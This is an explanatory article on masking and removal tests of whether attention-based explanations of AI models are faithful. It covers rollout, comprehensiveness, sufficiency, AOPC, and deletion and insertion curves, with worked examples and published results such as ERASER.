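# Masking tests of whether attention-based explanations are faithful

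## Attention maps and what they claim to explain

Attention is a computation inside many AI models, including most current language models and many image models. It combines information from different parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. The model gives each part a non-negative attention weight, which sets that part's share of the combination, and the weights in one attention step sum to one. The model computes these weights whenever it produces an answer, so researchers and developers often display them as a picture, with heavily weighted words or patches in bright colours, and present it as a map of what the model relied on. A common test of such an attention map is to remove the inputs with the most attention and measure how far the model's performance falls. What a fall proves depends on what the map was meant to show.

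Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) introduced attention for translating English into French in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, and plotted the attention weights as maps in the same paper. When their model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further along, as a bilingual reader would expect. They took the maps to show which English words mattered for each French word. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the transformer, the design behind most large models today, almost entirely out of attention, and suggested that easier interpretation might be a side benefit.

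### From scores to a weighted sum

Suppose a model has to classify "a dreadful film" as praise or blame. It first turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The attention step then gives each word a score. In a transformer, the position gathering information has a query vector, each word has a key vector, and the score is the dot product of the two, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each vector. Say the scores are 0 for "a", 2 for "dreadful" and 1 for "film".

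A function called softmax turns scores into weights. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Each word also has a value vector, the content it passes on, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

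Real value vectors hold dozens of numbers or more. If we simplify each one to a single number, with 0.1 for "a", 3 for "dreadful" and 0.5 for "film", the output is about 2.1, and "dreadful" contributes 2.0 of it.

Here the word with the most weight also contributes the most, but this isn't guaranteed. If the value for "dreadful" were 0.1 instead of 3, the word would contribute 0.07, less than the 0.12 from "film", which has about a third of its weight. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found this pattern in BERT, a much-studied transformer for text. Commas, full stops and the special token that separates two passages get very large weights, but their value vectors (after the head's output transformation) are short, so they add little. For the separator token, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. A map of raw weights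 would therefore highlight punctuation that the attention step hardly uses.

### One attention layer, or 144 heads

Much of the early research on attention as explanation used small text classifiers with a single attention step. In the typical case, which Bastings and Filippova (2020) describe in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, a recurrent network reads the text in both directions, one attention step pools the resulting vectors, and a classifier gives the label. The single step gives each word one weight, so the map needs no further decisions. Some of the classifiers that Serrano and Smith (2019) examined in *Is Attention Interpretable?* have two steps, one over the words of each sentence and one over the sentences.

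Transformers compute attention in every layer, so they don't produce a single map with one weight per token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Within each head, every position gathers information for itself and so has its own row of weights. The base version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a passage of 122 tokens produces 144 tables of 122 by 122, or about 2.1 million weights. Anyone who wants a map with one value per token must first reduce these weights to 122 numbers.

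Attention maps are also hard to interpret because the vector at a position soon stops standing for the word at that position. Each attention step adds a mixture of vectors from across the input, and the next layer attends to the mixtures. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated how much of each vector in BERT still comes from its own word by measuring how sensitive the vector is to small changes in each input word. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. However, a simple learned transformation could still recover 93% of the original tokens from the last layer, so a vector can identify its word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere.

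Single-layer classifiers have this problem too, because the recurrent network has already combined information from different words before attention is applied. Bahdanau and colleagues noted in 2014 that each of their vectors contained information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the nearby words.

This mixing can change which word a map highlights. If a model reads "dreadful film", the first layer might build the new vector for "film" with weight 0.8 on "dreadful" and 0.2 on "film", while the vector for "dreadful" draws only on itself. A final step then pools the two vectors for the classifier, with weight 0.9 on "film" and 0.1 on "dreadful". A map of that final step highlights "film", but 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 of the pooled mixture came from "dreadful" in the input.

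### Ways of making a map

The simplest method uses only the last layer, without addressing this problem. Transformers for images usually have an extra classification token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information about the whole picture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) shows the weights this token gives to each patch, with one map per head. The model was trained without labels, and its heads tend to pick out foreground objects. This result depends partly on the training method. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of vision transformers, found that in models trained on labels or captions, the middle-to-final layers show sparse repeating patterns with no apparent spatial meaning.

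Attention rollout tries to do the tracing. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the heads of each layer into one matrix $A_l$, whose rows hold the weights that each position gives to all the others. A transformer also adds each position's old vector to its new one (a residual connection), so they mix the matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for a position keeping its own content. Then they multiply the matrices of all $L$ layers:

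$$R = \hat A_L \cdots \hat A_2 \hat A_1, \qquad \hat A_l = \tfrac{1}{2} A_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Each entry of $R$ is a sum over every route from an input word to a final position, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows this calculation for three tokens. For images, the procedure has one more step. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) takes the classification token's row of the final matrix, reshapes it into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

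In the "dreadful film" example, the residual connection in the first layer means that "film" takes only 0.4 from "dreadful" and keeps 0.6. The traced shares become 0.46 for "dreadful" and 0.54 for "film", which puts "film" ahead again. The equal split can therefore determine which word gets the larger share, yet it ignores the lengths of the two vectors in a given model. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) points out that rollout also leaves out the value transformations, the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers between attention steps.

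Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw last-layer attention, 0.71 with rollout, and 0.70 with attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as pipe capacities. For a larger pretrained model that judges film reviews, they used gradients as the comparison instead, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The large gain on the grammar task may not carry over to other models.

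When a model handles both text and images, an attention map can link the two. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys from another. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses cross-attention to draw a heat map for each word of the prompt given to an image generator. Models that answer questions about pictures often place the image patches and the text in one sequence instead. The weights from a chosen text token to the patches can then be reshaped into a two-dimensional map for every layer and head, as *Enhancing Part-Level Point Grounding for Any Open-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) start from the token where the answer begins and average the heads. If a model compresses the patches before the language model receives them, they also multiply by the attention from the compression step.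 Finally, they divide by the map that the same image yields for a general request to describe it, because some patches attract attention whatever the question.

These recipes can give different maps for the same answer from the same model, so any test of "attention" evaluates only the recipe used to make the map.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people easily confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

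In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast MRI, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) describe a heat map that is plausible but unfaithful. It highlights a lesion, where a radiologist would look, but changing the highlighted region hardly affects the prediction. Conversely, a faithful map may highlight an irrelevant feature of the scan because the model uses it. Poolpol and colleagues add that last-layer attention and rollout are not tied to any class, so the map for a scan is the same whether one wants to explain "malignant" or "benign".

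Asking people whether a map looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could judge faithfulness by eye, they would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The definition remains in use, but nobody can directly observe a model's "reasoning process" and compare it with an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

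### Three claims in one map

Calling an attention map "faithful" can mean at least three things. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces an example that illustrates them. A model reads "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden." and has to answer "Where is Sandra?" The largest attention weight falls on the second "garden".

The weakest reading is that the output depended on information in the highlighted region of the input. This may well be false if the map highlights only the second "garden", because the text contains the word twice and the answer might stay the same if either one were removed. This is called redundancy, where the input contains several pieces of evidence and any one of them is enough. If the map highlights both occurrences, the reading is very likely true, since no other word in the text names a place.

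A stronger claim is that attention ranks inputs correctly, so an input with more attention always has more effect on the output. Serrano and Smith take displays of attention weights to imply this. In this example, it would mean that the second "garden" matters more than the first and, if "Sandra" has more weight than "travelled", that "Sandra" matters more too. Redundancy is a problem here as well, because a ranking treats each word's effect as separate, but removing one "garden" may have no effect unless the other is removed too. A map can also include the object that matters and still rank empty background near the top. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image patches, mostly background, that receive high attention whatever word the model is processing. Blocking the text from attending to these patches barely changed performance, while blocking the same number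 of random patches caused a significant drop.

Most people want the claim about the mechanism, that the model reached its answer by attending to those inputs. In the Sandra example, the natural explanation is that the model matched the name in the question to the second sentence and read off the place. But a model that always names the only place in the text would also answer "garden", and it would also fail if both mentions of the garden were deleted. Changing John's location to the kitchen would help to tell the two models apart, but deleting words would not. Attending to the right part of the input also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that attention inside the box containing the answer was clearly higher than the average for boxes of the same size in most layers, to a similar degree whether the model answered correctly or not.

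Removal tests check whether the inputs that a heat map marks as relevant matter to the model's output. The tester deletes or masks the inputs that the map ranks highest, reruns the model and compares the results. Most tests also include a run that removes random inputs, since almost any damage to the input can do some harm. Comprehensiveness is the best-known score of this kind. The tester can also remove the lowest-ranked inputs, which should change little. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) applies the test to a model that answers questions about images. Masking the regions with the most attention reduced accuracy far more than masking random ones, and the paper concludes that the attention faithfully captures the regions critical to the model's predictions. It is reasonable to infer from this result that the regions matter, but harder to infer that the model uses them through the attention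 step that produced the map, because masking a region removes it from every computation in the model.

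## How comprehensiveness and related scores are computed

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced comprehensiveness in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. The score starts from a rationale, meaning the set of words that an explanation picks out. The tester runs the model on the full text, deletes the rationale, runs the model again and subtracts the second probability from the first. For the companion score, sufficiency, the tester keeps the rationale and deletes everything else. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives its original answer on the full text $x$, and $r$ is the rationale, then

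$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Both scores follow the answer that the model gave at the start. If a model answers "forest" to a multiple-choice question, the tester tracks the probability of "forest" throughout, even if another option overtakes it after the deletion, and even if "forest" was wrong. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it, and low sufficiency, because the model does almost as well with nothing else. (The second name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means that the rationale is sufficient.)

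Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two rationales differently, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. This can happen because comprehensiveness gives no credit for redundant evidence, and sufficiency gives none for a word that works only in combination with others. Suppose a review complains that the jokes "fell flat" and calls the film "dreadful" and "awful", and the model is certain that the review is negative. Half of its confidence comes from "fell flat", which needs both words, and half from "dreadful" or "awful", either of which is enough. Deleting "flat" lowers the confidence by 0.5, while deleting "dreadful" doesn't change it because "awful" is still there, so "flat" scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "flat" leaves a confidence of 0, while keeping only "dreadful" leaves 0.5,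 so "dreadful" scores better on sufficiency.

### From attention weights to one number

An attention map gives every word a weight, so the tester has to choose a cutoff for which words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues offer two ways to do this. The simpler one takes the $k$ words with the highest weights, where $k$ is the average length of the human-marked rationales in that dataset. This takes little computation, but the result depends on a single cutoff.

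Their other method, adapted from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), averages over several amounts of removed text. Samek and colleagues tested heat maps for image classifiers in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They overwrote the 100 highest-ranked regions of an image one after another, and averaged the fall in the classifier's score over all steps and images. They called the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Because the texts in ERASER differ widely in length, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words instead of fixed numbers of words.

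$$\text{comprehensiveness (AOPC)} = \frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \big[\, p(x) - p(x \setminus r_k) \,\big]$$

Here $|B| = 5$ is the number of cuts, and $r_k$ is the set of words removed at cut $k$. The sum starts at $k = 0$, where the tester removes nothing and the drop is zero, so it has six terms and the formula divides by six.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90, and the tester removes words first in order of attention and then in a random order:

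| Words removed | Probability, attention order | Drop | Probability, random order | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The drops in the attention order add up to 1.17, and 1.17 / 6 = 0.195. In the random order they add up to 0.37, which gives about 0.062, so attention scores about three times as high as chance. This is decent evidence for the claim about the region, since the words near the top evidently held information that the answer depended on, but weaker evidence for the claim about the ranking. The tester could shuffle the words between the 20% and 50% marks, almost a third of the text, without changing any number in the table, and the same is true of the words in the bottom half.

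The size of the score also depends on conventions for averaging and removing words. With the zero step included, a model that starts at 0.90 can't score above 0.75, even if its confidence falls to zero at the first cut. Dividing by five instead of six would raise a score of 0.195 to 0.234. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the zero step and removes one word at a time until none are left. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the zero step but cuts at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. This will usually give a higher score for the same map, because three of ERASER's five cuts remove 10% or less. Rounding also matters when texts are short. In the ERASER dataset with the shortest texts, the average input has 16 tokens, so a 1% cut is about a sixth of a token, and the software removes either nothing or one whole token, depending on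 how it rounds.

DeYoung and colleagues also define an AOPC version of sufficiency "analogously". Taken literally, its zero step keeps no words, so the first term is the drop from the full text to an empty one. That term will often be the largest of the six, whereas the first term in comprehensiveness is always zero.

### Negative scores

Sometimes the model becomes more confident after the deletion. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.93, comprehensiveness is −0.03. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive if the deleted words were the reason for the prediction. One possible cause is that the map highlighted evidence against the answer, such as a word of praise in a review that the model judged negative. Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them can't mark a word as counting against the answer. Another possible cause is that the model responds erratically to the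 shortened text because it is an unusual input.

A negative sufficiency score appears to be a good result, because the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text. ERASER reports an average sufficiency of −0.154 on a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, using rationales from LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the original model's responses to altered inputs. But the model being explained had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances two kinds of error) of only 0.47. When a model is that poor at its task, it isn't clear what a rise in its confidence means.

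Averaging can hide negative scores completely. If removing the top words lowers the predicted probability by 0.20 on half of the texts and raises it by 0.20 on the other half, the mean is zero, the same as for a map whose top words have no effect on any text. Reporting the spread of scores would show the difference.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Research on images tends to use the whole curve. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) remove pixels from most to least important, plot the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed, and measure the area under this deletion curve. A good map makes the probability fall early, so a small area is better. They also compute an insertion curve, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the most important pixels first. A large area is better for this curve, because the model should recognise the object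 after only a few pixels are restored.

Comprehensiveness and the deletion area use the same measurements but weight them differently. If the points from the example above are plotted on an axis from 0% to 50% and joined with straight lines, the average height of the curve is about 0.57 for the attention order and 0.79 for the random one. The average drops from the starting 0.90 are therefore 0.33 and 0.11, compared with 0.195 and 0.062 in the ERASER version. The interval from 20% to 50% gets three fifths of the weight in the area because it covers three fifths of the axis, while in ERASER the cuts at 1%, 5% and 10% supply half of the six terms. A map that finds the two or three decisive words but orders the rest badly will therefore look better on ERASER's formula than on the area.

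Deletion and insertion can favour different maps. The method proposed in *RISE* does especially well on insertion, while a rival method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) does best on deletion. According to that paper, deletion rewards sharp maps because it starts from the original image, where removing a few well-chosen patches is enough to lower the probability. Insertion starts far from any real image, so a map that spreads over secondary details restores more of the information the model uses. The paper prefers deletion because it tests the model closer to the image being explained. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses both tests and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. This gives a single score for ranking methods, but a sharp map with a low deletion area and a diffuse map with a high insertion area can get the same score.

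### Removing the least relevant inputs

The deletion tests described so far all remove the highest-ranked words first, an order Samek and colleagues call "most relevant first." Removing the lowest-ranked words first should change the model's output little if the ranking is good. Edin and colleagues point out that, over a full run, this test is closely related to sufficiency, because removing the lowest-ranked 80% of the words is the same as keeping the top 20%.

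Removing the highest-ranked parts of an input first can't expose mistakes at the bottom of the ranking, so the bottom needs its own test. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes a map from an older method that gave positive scores to the background of a picture and to a second animal, a zebra, which was evidence against the class being explained. The most-relevant-first test missed these errors as long as those scores were lower than the scores on the correct animal. The paper's own method, which can give negative scores, did about as well as the older method in that test and clearly better when the lowest-ranked parts were removed first.

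*DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, runs the removal in descending, ascending and random order, and also measures the area between the descending and ascending curves. Suppose removal from the bottom in the earlier example gives 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.86. The gaps between these values and the attention column are 0, 0.02, 0.10, 0.21, 0.34 and 0.46, and their mean is 0.188. The expected gap for a random ranking is zero, because its top and bottom are interchangeable. The score therefore tests the claim about the ranking more directly than comprehensiveness does, though mostly at the ranking's two extremes. Nobody has to judge how large a fall is impressive, because the damage that any removal would do affects both curves.

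### Accuracy instead of probability

Many studies of images and vision-language models use accuracy over a dataset instead of the probability. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) masks 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting from the top or bottom of the ranking, and measures the area under the accuracy curve. *TensorLens* (2026) uses the same kind of test with a range of 0% to 30%.

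Accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes. If the example above is a two-way choice and the original answer was right, the model still gives that answer after 20% of the words are removed, when its confidence is 0.55, and its answer changes only at the last cut. When words are removed in random order, the answer never changes. Accuracy misses all the loss of confidence before the last cut, which makes it an insensitive measure for a confident model. Its advantage is that it ignores small shifts in confidence that would never have affected the model's users.

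Unlike comprehensiveness, which depends only on the model's original prediction, accuracy also depends on the correct answers. If masking turns 150 right answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points although 200 predictions changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids this cancellation by counting how often the prediction differs from the original, whether or not either is correct. It also removes the same number of tokens for each explanation method, so that no method scores higher by removing more. Chance accuracy also limits how far accuracy can fall. A model that starts at 70% can lose about 45 points before reaching chance with four answer options, but only about 20 with two.

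An accuracy drop also describes a whole dataset rather than any single map in it. The accuracy loss in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, for instance, could come from a large effect on some questions and none on others, so it supports the claim about the region only on average.

### Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Comprehensiveness and the area under the deletion curve both depend on the model's initial confidence, and comprehensiveness can't exceed it. If a second model's probabilities are exactly half of those in the attention column (0.45, 0.44, 0.40 and so on), both scores are half as large, with comprehensiveness at about 0.098, even though the model lost the same proportion of its confidence at every step. High comprehensiveness and a small area both count as signs of faithfulness, so the less confident model looks less faithful by comprehensiveness and more faithful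 by area.

Florez-Zela (2026) found this effect with real detections in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*. The study applied one pedestrian detector to two sets of driving footage, PIE and JAAD, and computed deletion areas for 300 detected pedestrians from each. The mean area rose from 0.083 for the third of detections with the lowest confidence to 0.200 for the highest third in PIE, and from 0.039 to 0.161 in JAAD. The area had a rank correlation of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD with the strength of the detection before any pixels were removed. The overall correlation was about as high, 0.74, for a second explanation method that works quite differently, so the larger areas are probably a product of the measure rather than a sign that the most confident detections have the least faithful explanations.

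Florez-Zela found that dividing each area by the starting strength was unstable where the detector could barely find the pedestrian, so the study instead compared the two datasets only among detections of similar starting strength. In the three middle groups, the areas for PIE were still larger, by 0.034 to 0.048. Some of the difference between the datasets therefore remained, and only the comparison by confidence had to be dropped.

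Scores from different models aren't comparable even when the models start at the same confidence, because a score also depends on how many inputs a model uses. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two toy models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs and start at 1.0. The first has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Removing its inputs in that order produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.75. The second has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its mean drop is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second model scores higher because it relies mostly on one input.

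They propose to rescale each score by the lowest and highest values that any removal order could achieve for that model and that input:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both toy models then score 1. The limits for real models differ widely. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, about 3.6 million for ten words, but a search that follows only the most promising orders gets close. This search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens.

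Normalisation changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On a dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between plain and normalised comprehensiveness scores was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Plain scores therefore seem safe enough for comparing an attention map with another map of the same model, but not for comparing how faithful attention is in different models. Edin and colleagues count eleven studies at leading conferences and journals that compare plain scores across models.

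The practice continues in work by Tropeano and colleagues, who removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five language models and used the ERASER formula to test whether explanations became less faithful. The explanations came from LIME and a similar method, not from attention. They found that faithfulness often declined, but a pruned model is a different model, with its own limits. Pruning also disturbed the match between the models' confidence and their accuracy, so some of the decline may come from changes in confidence.

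### Soft removal

The scores above either delete a word or leave it alone. Two maps with the same top ten words therefore get the same score at that cutoff, even if one map gives nearly all its weight to a single word. Deleting whole words can also produce out-of-distribution inputs. Zhao and Aletras (2023) address both problems in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* by erasing part of each word's vector, based on the word's importance score $a_i$. For soft comprehensiveness, they set each number in word $i$'s vector to zero with probability $a_i$. In the "a dreadful film" example from the previous section, with weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, this erases on average 9% of the numbers for "a", 67% for "dreadful" and 24% for "film". Soft sufficiency instead keeps each number with probability $a_i$.

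They also divide the drop by the drop that follows when the whole input is set to zero:

$$\text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(x')\big)}{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(\mathbf{0})\big)}$$

where $x'$ is the damaged text and $\mathbf{0}$ the zeroed one. If the model starts at 0.90, falls to 0.70 after the soft removal and would fall to 0.50 on a zeroed input, the score is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. This goes some way towards correcting for starting confidence. The maximum in the numerator turns every negative result into zero, though, so a map whose removal makes the model more confident ties with one whose removal does nothing.

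To compare the soft scores with the ordinary ones, Zhao and Aletras measured how often each score ranks an explanation from a real method above a random one. Across four datasets and five methods, soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and ordinary comprehensiveness, normalised in the same way, in 39.4%. For attention, the figures were 52.5% and 40.4%. The soft score is clearly better, but chance would give 50%, so it is hardly a reliable way to judge single explanations. The test also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is exactly what is disputed for attention.

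*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in the soft scores. How much of the text is erased depends on the average size of the importance scores, which differs greatly between explanation methods. Raw attention weights are an extreme case. They sum to one, so soft removal erases one word's worth of numbers in total, however long the text is. The problem remains when the importance scores are on a larger scale. On film reviews, using a version of the soft scores adapted to models that generate text, soft sufficiency kept an expected 17 words for attention and 80 for random importance scores, so the random scores got the better result, 0.132 against 0.052 (higher is better).

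Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each map so that the average comes out at a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. For a target of one half, an exponent of about 0.565 turns 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 into roughly 0.26, 0.80 and 0.45. The order of the words stays the same, and every map now keeps or removes the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

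With this correction, attention beat random scores on sufficiency in both language models tested, by 0.493 to 0.427 in the first and 0.461 to 0.365 in the second, averaged over five datasets. On comprehensiveness the two were almost level, with attention slightly behind in the first model (0.768 to 0.779) and slightly ahead in the second (0.507 to 0.499). Attention's apparent loss on sufficiency was therefore largely due to how many words each map kept.

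Huang and Chan raise another problem, which also affects ordinary removal. When the input changes, the model computes new attention weights, so the second run no longer uses the weights in the map. They therefore describe a variant that keeps the original attention weights while damaging the words, so a drop comes mainly from the words' lost content. This variant comes somewhat closer to testing the claim about the mechanism, but a damaged word still affects the output through every layer and head, not only those that produced the map.

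## Removing high-attention inputs from trained models

The most direct removal tests leave a trained model unchanged and delete inputs in order of attention. DeYoung and colleagues ran such a test on all seven ERASER datasets when they introduced the comprehensiveness metric, and attention mostly scored little better than randomly chosen words.

### Attention in the ERASER results

For five of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues used BERT followed by a recurrent network and a single attention step that pools the result. The texts in the other two, Evidence Inference (reports of medical trials) and BoolQ (Wikipedia passages with yes/no questions), were too long for BERT, so they used fixed word vectors instead. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word), by LIME, and at random. The random scores are averages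 over ten runs. The first four columns of numbers give comprehensiveness, and the last two give the match with the evidence that people marked.

| Dataset | Attention | Random | Gradient | LIME | Human match, attention | Human match, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.417 | 0.259 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.081 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.395 | 0.357 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.606 | 0.594 |
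| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.525 | 0.074 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 0.506 | 0.014 |

On film reviews (Movies), removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence more than twice as much as removing random words. This supports the claim that the model relies on high-attention words, at least on average. Attention also did well on the sufficiency test, in which the model keeps only the top words. Confidence fell by an average of 0.097, compared with 0.330 when the model kept random words. Attention failed this test on e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping the top words lowered confidence by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words.

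On FEVER (checking claims against source texts), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CoS-E (common-sense questions), attention beat random words by less than 0.01. The table in ERASER has no margins of error for these scores, so the differences may be noise.

LIME scored between 0.21 and 0.22 on the same three datasets with the same models, so the texts did contain small sets of words whose removal hurt the model. Attention's low scores therefore don't just reflect a lack of such words, as could happen if the evidence were redundant. Attention did not rank these words near the top, which counts against the claim about the ranking. The comparison does favour LIME, because it builds its explanations from the model's responses to texts with words missing, which is very similar to the test itself. Gradients have no such advantage, and they also beat attention on all seven datasets.

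The two datasets with long texts are less informative. The models performed poorly on both tasks, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47, and no ranking reached 0.05 on comprehensiveness. A removal test can't separate good explanations from bad ones if the model's output hardly changes when half of the text is removed.

The human-match columns measure plausibility, which is how consistently a ranking puts the words that people marked above the words they didn't. A perfect score is 1. Attention had the best match of the four rankings on five datasets, but it did slightly worse than random scores on FEVER. On Evidence Inference it scored 0.506 against 0.014 for random scores, even though removing the words it highlighted had no effect on the model's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues take these results as a sign that attention can give plausible explanations that aren't faithful. They suspect this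 happens because the model mixes words before the attention step.

### When removal raises confidence

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, count how often a model becomes more confident after losing its most-attended input, which an average drop can hide. They take the one input $x^*$ with the largest weight, ignoring any minus sign, and remove it. If $w(x^*)$ is its weight and $p$ the probability of the original answer, the explanation fails when

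$$w(x^*) \cdot \big[\, p(x) - p(x \setminus x^*) \,\big] < 0$$

A positive weight should mean that the input supported the model's answer, so removing that input should lower the answer's probability. Removing an input with a negative weight should raise it. Attention weights are never negative, so an attention map fails this test whenever removing an input makes the model more confident in its answer.

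The tests covered nine datasets and six tasks, from judging sentiment to answering questions about pictures. Four of the eight model designs were small text classifiers with one attention step. The other four answered questions about images, and two of those were transformers. Because the removal method can affect the result, the failure rates are averages over three methods: deleting the input, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a mask token (or a vector of zeros for an image region).

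In the non-transformer models, raw attention failed in 31% of cases, compared with 43% for random scores. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient reduced the failure rate to 7%. The gradient measures how the answer's score would change if that attention weight rose slightly, so it is negative for an input that counts against the answer. In the transformers, raw attention failed in 45% of cases, hardly better than the 47% for random scores, and multiplying by the gradient reduced this only to 29%.

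Multiplying attention by the gradient helps in two ways, which Liu and colleagues separated by testing variants. On VQA 2.0, a large set of questions about images, raw attention failed 40% of the time and attention multiplied by the full gradient failed 6%. Using only the gradient's sign lowered the failure rate to 27%, even though in a model with a single set of attention weights this keeps the same input at the top and only marks it as support or opposition. Using only the gradient's size, which keeps every weight positive but can change which input comes first, lowered the rate to 25%. Raw attention therefore fails partly because it cannot mark opposition and partly because it puts the wrong input at the top. If "effect" means the size of the change in either direction, only putting the wrong input at the top is a ranking mistake.

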